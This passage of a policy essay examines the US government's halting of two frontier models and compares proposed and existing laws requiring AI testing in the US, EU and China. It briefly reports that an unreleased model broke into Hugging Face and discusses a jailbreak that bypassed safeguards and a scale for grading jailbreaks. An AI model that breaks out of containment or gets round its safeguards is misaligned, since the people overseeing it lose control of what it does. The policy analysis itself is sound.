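If the harm would be 20 times the cost of withdrawing the model, a 6% chance of serious danger is enough to justify withdrawal. But the estimated probability changes as testers learn more. One of the most useful tests is whether older models can do the same thing, because if they can, withdrawing the new one prevents little harm.

Anthropic ran that test. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted its model back, so its account needs checking. It also conflicts with the press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, in which the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. But Anthropic named the models, so officials could have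 repeated the comparison within days.

Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had made the recall necessary. Kessler told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Commerce has not published the assessment, so it is impossible to tell whether CAISI changed its mind or had never recommended a recall.

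The evidence supports a short suspension of Fable 5 better than an 18-day one, and it gives little support for withdrawing Mythos 5 at all. Officials could also have started with a milder step, such as asking Anthropic to block all cyber requests on Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI repeated the tests. Rasser (2026) argues for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

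Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would use four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much more a user can do than with existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort a real attack would still take.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find the technique.

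By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth. With a shared scale, officials and the company could have argued about specific scores rather than whether the flaw was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon". But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so an independent body such as CAISI should at least check the scoring.

### Whether a developer can refuse a review

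Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, which disclaims any preclearance requirement. The letter did not formally contradict the order, because he used a different law. But it changed what developers could expect if they turned down a voluntary review.

Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that any developer tempted to skip the order's process now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. His reply is the best evidence that the review is not fully voluntary, because he is the official in charge of export controls and he linked them to the review himself.

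Whether a developer accepts a review depends on how likely it thinks a letter is if it refuses. Suppose a review would delay a launch by five days, and refusing it would bring a one-in-three chance of an 18-day suspension. The developer would lose six days of sales on average by refusing, compared with five by accepting, so it should accept. If the chance of a letter were one in ten, it would lose less than two days on average by refusing, so on these numbers it should refuse. The developer could also lose customers who have built products on its model if the model can be withdrawn overnight, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown hung over Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

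The order gives developers other reasons to take part. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points to the classified benchmark and the government's role in choosing partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The June case does not show, however, that the government punishes companies for refusing a review. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and UK AISI for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. Officials say that after the release it refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Cooperating before launch did not protect the company from a letter, which makes a review less valuable to a developer. The letter also makes any informal request from the White House harder to refuse.

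No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the order and then released its model, so the consequences are untested. For an American company that sells access to a closed model, the review is voluntary in law but probably not in practice. The threat of export controls is weaker for other developers. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones. Fable 5 was easy to halt only because it ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once they are published. The regulations also generally exempt published software. A letter to an American open-weight developer would probably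 have to arrive before publication to have any effect, and a letter to a Chinese developer would achieve very little.

A developer considering a refusal would want to know what finding triggers a letter and what would end its restrictions. The four House members asked Lutnick for both sets of criteria and asked whether he planned to send letters to other developers. BIS could answer part of this by publishing the technical features that concern it, and Mayer Brown suggests using an existing holding category on the control list. Speaking about regulation in general, Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more of it "equates to more national security".

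## Laws that make testing compulsory

American officials have so far relied on developers' consent, on their wish to sell to the government, and on laws that Congress passed for other purposes. A statute could require testing instead. California, the European Union and China already have laws that do part of this, and members of Congress have proposed several more. These laws and bills require quite different things, though people tend to call them all "mandatory testing".

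### Four legal designs

The least demanding kind of law requires a developer to test its own model and either publish the results or report them to officials. It does not require the developer to give outsiders access to the model. A stricter kind requires the developer to give a private evaluator access to its models, records and staff. The developer normally chooses and pays the evaluator, as a company does its auditor.

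If a government has the power to examine a model, its officials or experts working for it can demand access and run their own tests. CAISI and UK AISI already run such tests, but only when the developer agrees. Preclearance is the strictest design because the developer may not release the model until the government approves it.

Preclearance bars a developer from releasing a model until officials approve it. People often confuse it with a power to halt a model, which lets the developer go ahead unless officials step in. Under a halting power, a slow or understaffed agency doesn't delay launches, but it may miss a dangerous one.

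Several laws combine these designs. The table places each by its main way of checking what developers do.

| Law or proposal | Design | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Duty to test and disclose | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to test and disclose | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Government power to examine | Enforceable against frontier developers since August 2026 |
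| China's generative AI measures | Preclearance | In force since August 2023 |
| Great American AI Act | Duty to admit an outside evaluator | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Duty to admit an outside evaluator | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Duty to admit an outside evaluator | Leaked in October 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government power to examine | Bill in the Senate |
| MONITOR Act | Preclearance | Bill in the Senate |

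### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's rescinded order. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them.

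The company still chooses the tests. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them, and a developer that used no outside evaluator could comply by saying so. But unlike the 2023 White House commitments, the law has penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in that much roughly every 40 minutes in 2025, so bad publicity probably deters it more than the fine does. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law.

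New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to it in December 2025. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law drops that ban. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the New York law while calling for a federal one.

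### The European Union's power to examine a model

The EU AI Act gives a government body the means to check what developers report. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered by these rules but not by SB 53.

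The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises this in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
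2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.
4. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

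A fine of 3% of 2025 sales would be about $390 million for OpenAI and about $12 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Fines that large give the AI Office far more leverage than California has.

The office's powers are weaker before release. The act largely exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the market, so the office would probably have struggled to demand access to the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Developers also do not need approval to release a model.

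A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a risk report for each model around the time of its launch and, in many cases, to use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and prove in some other way that it does.

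### Approval before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company can't offer its chatbot to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has accepted the filing. The system is therefore closer to preclearance than anything in the United States or Europe.

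The assessment mainly covers what a model writes and does not test whether it can take over a company's network. The national standard lists 31 risks, many of them political, and requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

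The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, which excludes research and services that only foreigners use. Strict approval in China therefore does little to protect other countries from hacking with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to block foreigners from the country's most advanced models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

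### The comparison with medicines

People who favour preclearance often compare AI models with medicines. In the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The useful part of this comparison is that the burden of proof falls on the company. The company that will profit from the drug pays for the trials, and officials don't have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

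The comparison with drug approval fails because a model's harms are harder to test for. A drug stays the same after approval, and any harm falls mostly on the people who take it, so researchers can follow patients and count the injuries. A developer keeps changing its model, and the model may harm people who never used it, as when a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The damage depends partly on how well the hospital has patched its software, which no trial of the model can reveal.

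Delay also affects drugs and AI models differently. The FDA aims to complete a standard review within about ten months of accepting the application, and free copies of the drug aren't usually available in the meantime. Open-weight models catch up with frontier models in hacking within about seven months, so during a review that long, attackers could get an equivalent model before defenders got the one under review.

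### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier safety grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

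On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in.

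The bill divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
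| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Give a licensed evaluator continuing access |

The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. The evaluator judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as reducing risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private organisation must therefore weigh benefits such as medical research against a small chance of disaster, and the bill gives no method for comparing them.

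The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the evaluator to report at least every six months. The evaluator would send each report to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings first. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

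An evaluator that approves a dangerous model can lose its licence, but victims could successfully sue it only if they proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This protection might be necessary to attract evaluators, because damages could be enormous, but it also removes a reason for them to be careful.

These checks would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first evaluator immediately, the largest developers would have until the end of June 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that December.

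Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and contact people. This requirement isn't a licence, because the statement doesn't cover whether the model is safe and the bill doesn't make anyone responsible for approving its launch.

### Emergency orders

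The commerce secretary could issue an order halting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model that existed only on the developer's servers. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

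This procedure would provide much of what was missing when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Provisional orders could still take effect before a hearing, as Lutnick's letter did.

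According to Trahan's office, the procedure would become the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter for the same reason. But an official might give a different reason, such as the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the model, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

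The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would replace working laws with duties that in some cases start more than a year later.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says a company spokesperson called the bill's proposals "sensible policies". The bill defines a catastrophe in almost the same way as the FRONTIER Act. The two differ mainly in who checks the models and who can stop them.

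| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| When they must report an imminent danger | Within 72 hours of identifying it | Within 72 hours of finishing the assessment |
| Who decides on a halt | The commerce secretary, subject to later court review | A federal court, if the department asks |
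| Future standards | The under secretary writes minimum requirements | The department can't set standards for evaluators or safe models |

The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a halt would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would not ignore that harm altogether, because the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophe. But judges might demand very strong proof if the harm of a halt is the only one they are explicitly told to consider.

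Self-certification is the draft's weakest feature. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft forbids developers to tie an evaluator's payment to the result, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

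After its exclusion from defence contracts and the June export letter, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved before a halt. That protection from officials would also suit its business. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded after the leak that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government do the testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over information such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least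 $1 million a day.

The bill makes participation a condition of release but sets no standard that a model must meet, so it does not amount to preclearance. The senators' 2023 outline went further, calling for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Their 2025 bill would also require the department to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and that plan could include licensing.

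Giving officials the weights would solve the problem of shallow access. It would also put the most valuable files of several competing companies in one department, where a single theft could do more harm than a theft from any one developer.

### The case for compulsion

Voluntary testing covers only developers that agree to it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether some models are risky enough to justify a federal requirement to test them before release. No major American developer is publicly known to have refused a review, which is an argument for the present system, but the threat of export controls may explain their cooperation. Under a statute, companies would at least know when that threat applied. A statute would also cover developers with little reason to fear export controls, such as an American company about to publish its model's weights.

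Competition also makes it expensive for a developer to wait. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $200 million in lost sales if its rivals launch first, but only $50 million if they all have to wait. A developer that values the added safety at $100 million will do the testing if a law binds everyone, and skip it otherwise. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were making a version of this argument. Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea without helping to work out the details.

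Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is the best counterexample, because no law required it. But Anthropic could still give the model to selected companies, and it had no equally capable rival at the time. A developer in a closer race would find that decision much harder. A law doesn't fully solve this problem, because an American statute has little power over competitors abroad.

The third complaint is that private arrangements escape public scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements between NIST and developers did not provide for public transparency about testing. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards it used to judge a model, which agencies decided, and what a company could do about an unfavourable decision. Under a contract or a classified framework, such questions can go unanswered indefinitely.

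Compulsory testing can also be secret. The FRONTIER Act would exempt evaluators' reports from freedom of information requests and let companies redact the public versions. Companies would have to justify each redaction, though, and officials could challenge excessive ones. This would be a modest improvement over an unpublished framework.

### The case against compulsion

Delay is a serious objection to preclearance but a fairly weak one to the other designs. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its test results on launch day, and the FRONTIER Act's evaluators would work alongside the company's own staff. In a release like Project Glasswing, where a developer gives a model to partners in confidence for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act would let the developer postpone its public report if it sent the report to the under secretary by the time the partners received the model.

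Opponents also fear that rules for American companies will help Chinese ones. By contrast, the five senators called for consistent rules in their letter, warning that customers who had seen models disappear without explanation would turn to foreign suppliers. Bresnick told Fortune that Chinese models appeal to customers mainly because they are cheap and can be freely modified, although he agreed that unpredictable regulation makes things worse. If he is right, a moderate testing law would make little difference to Chinese developers' sales, but a long compulsory delay could still affect them.

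A better reason for caution is that the tests are immature. If a law set a pass mark, developers could end up training their models to beat outdated tests, or a flawed test could block a harmless model. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by regulating evaluators instead of specifying the tests, and an evaluator would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This is sensible, but deciding when a method is obsolete takes the kind of expert staff that CAISI lacks.

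Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in sales. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers by saying that not every developer needs the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The tiers protect small companies, but spending alone would be a better measure of the danger. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would not meet the revenue test, so it would need neither an auditor nor an evaluator.

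The computation threshold has a similar flaw. The under secretary could raise it but not lower it, so officials would have to ask Congress to change the law as training became more efficient.

Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because the events of 2026 support it. An administration that punished a developer for criticism could use a testing law the same way, by finding an imminent risk in one company's model and overlooking the same risk in another's. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary make the final decision without the agreement of the under secretary, whom the secretary also appoints.

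Officials have already used export and purchasing laws against a developer, and they would keep those powers if Congress voted down a testing law. Passing a testing law that limits the government's power is a stronger remedy. An emergency order with written reasons, an expiry date and court review protects a company more than an export letter does. Congress could also require a judge's approval within days of a provisional order, which would keep much of the speed of the FRONTIER Act and some of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

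### The appeal to the United Nations

A national testing law leaves foreign rivals free to skip the tests, which gave developers one reason to seek international cooperation. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called for a US-led international coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council.

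Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to "establish common standards" for testing. Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story, says both also wanted to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, refused on behalf of the United States, telling the council that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or constraining it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticized the idea of rival technology blocs and promoted open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

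*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported that some analysts and former government evaluators had told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Three weeks later, Anthropic's leaked draft gave that suspicion some support. But a self-interested company can still be right that it will test more thoroughly if its competitors have to do the same.

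Six days after the council meeting, both companies signed the White House accord, which had no penalties and no foreign signatories. Britain still intends to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Without the United States, those standards would not bind most frontier developers in their home country. But the EU can impose its rules on any developer that sells models in Europe, so a group of large markets could set testing requirements that American companies would find expensive to ignore.
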